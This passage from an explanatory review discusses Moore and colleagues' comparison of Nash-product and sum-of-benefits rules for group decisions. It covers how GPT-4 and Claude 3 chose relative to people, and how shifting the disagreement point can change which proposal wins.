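GPT-4 preferred the Nash option to the largest sum by a wider margin than people did. But when both rules recommended the same proposal, and the benefits were limited to 1, 51 and 101, it usually picked that proposal no more often than chance. It did better only when the prompt described how to calculate the product of the benefits. Claude 3 showed a similar pattern, and smaller models were further from people's choices. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current ones may behave differently.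 Still, GPT-4's results are a reason not to infer that a model follows a rule just because it often agrees with the rule's answers.

The choice between the two formulas may rarely matter in practice. When Moore and colleagues applied both to three existing collections of moral judgements, the formulas disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in one, 3 of 291 in another, and 89 of 12,600 in the Moral Machine data, which record whom people think a self-driving car should save. Moore and colleagues also describe an earlier project that used a reward model to predict how much each person would agree with a language model's consensus statements, then ranked the statements by combining those predictions. It made little difference whether the researchers multiplied the predictions, added them or took the lowest.

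The disagreement point received less attention. Moore and colleagues stipulated it, and argue that this is not a large assumption because valuing what happens without an agreement is much like valuing any other option. Stipulating it is reasonable in their scenarios, where every proposal improves on the present service for every group. Present practice is therefore a natural default, and no group has a reason to veto any proposal. Rules A and B, by contrast, each leave one group worse off than present practice.

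Small changes to the default can also change which option has the highest Nash product. Moore and colleagues state that the disagreement point is 1, but their formula multiplies the raw benefits, which measures gains from 0. Suppose one proposal is worth (2, 101, 101) to the three groups and another is worth (20, 31, 31). If gains are measured from 0, the products are 20,402 and 19,220, so the first proposal wins. If they are measured from 1, the products are 10,000 and 17,100, so the second wins.
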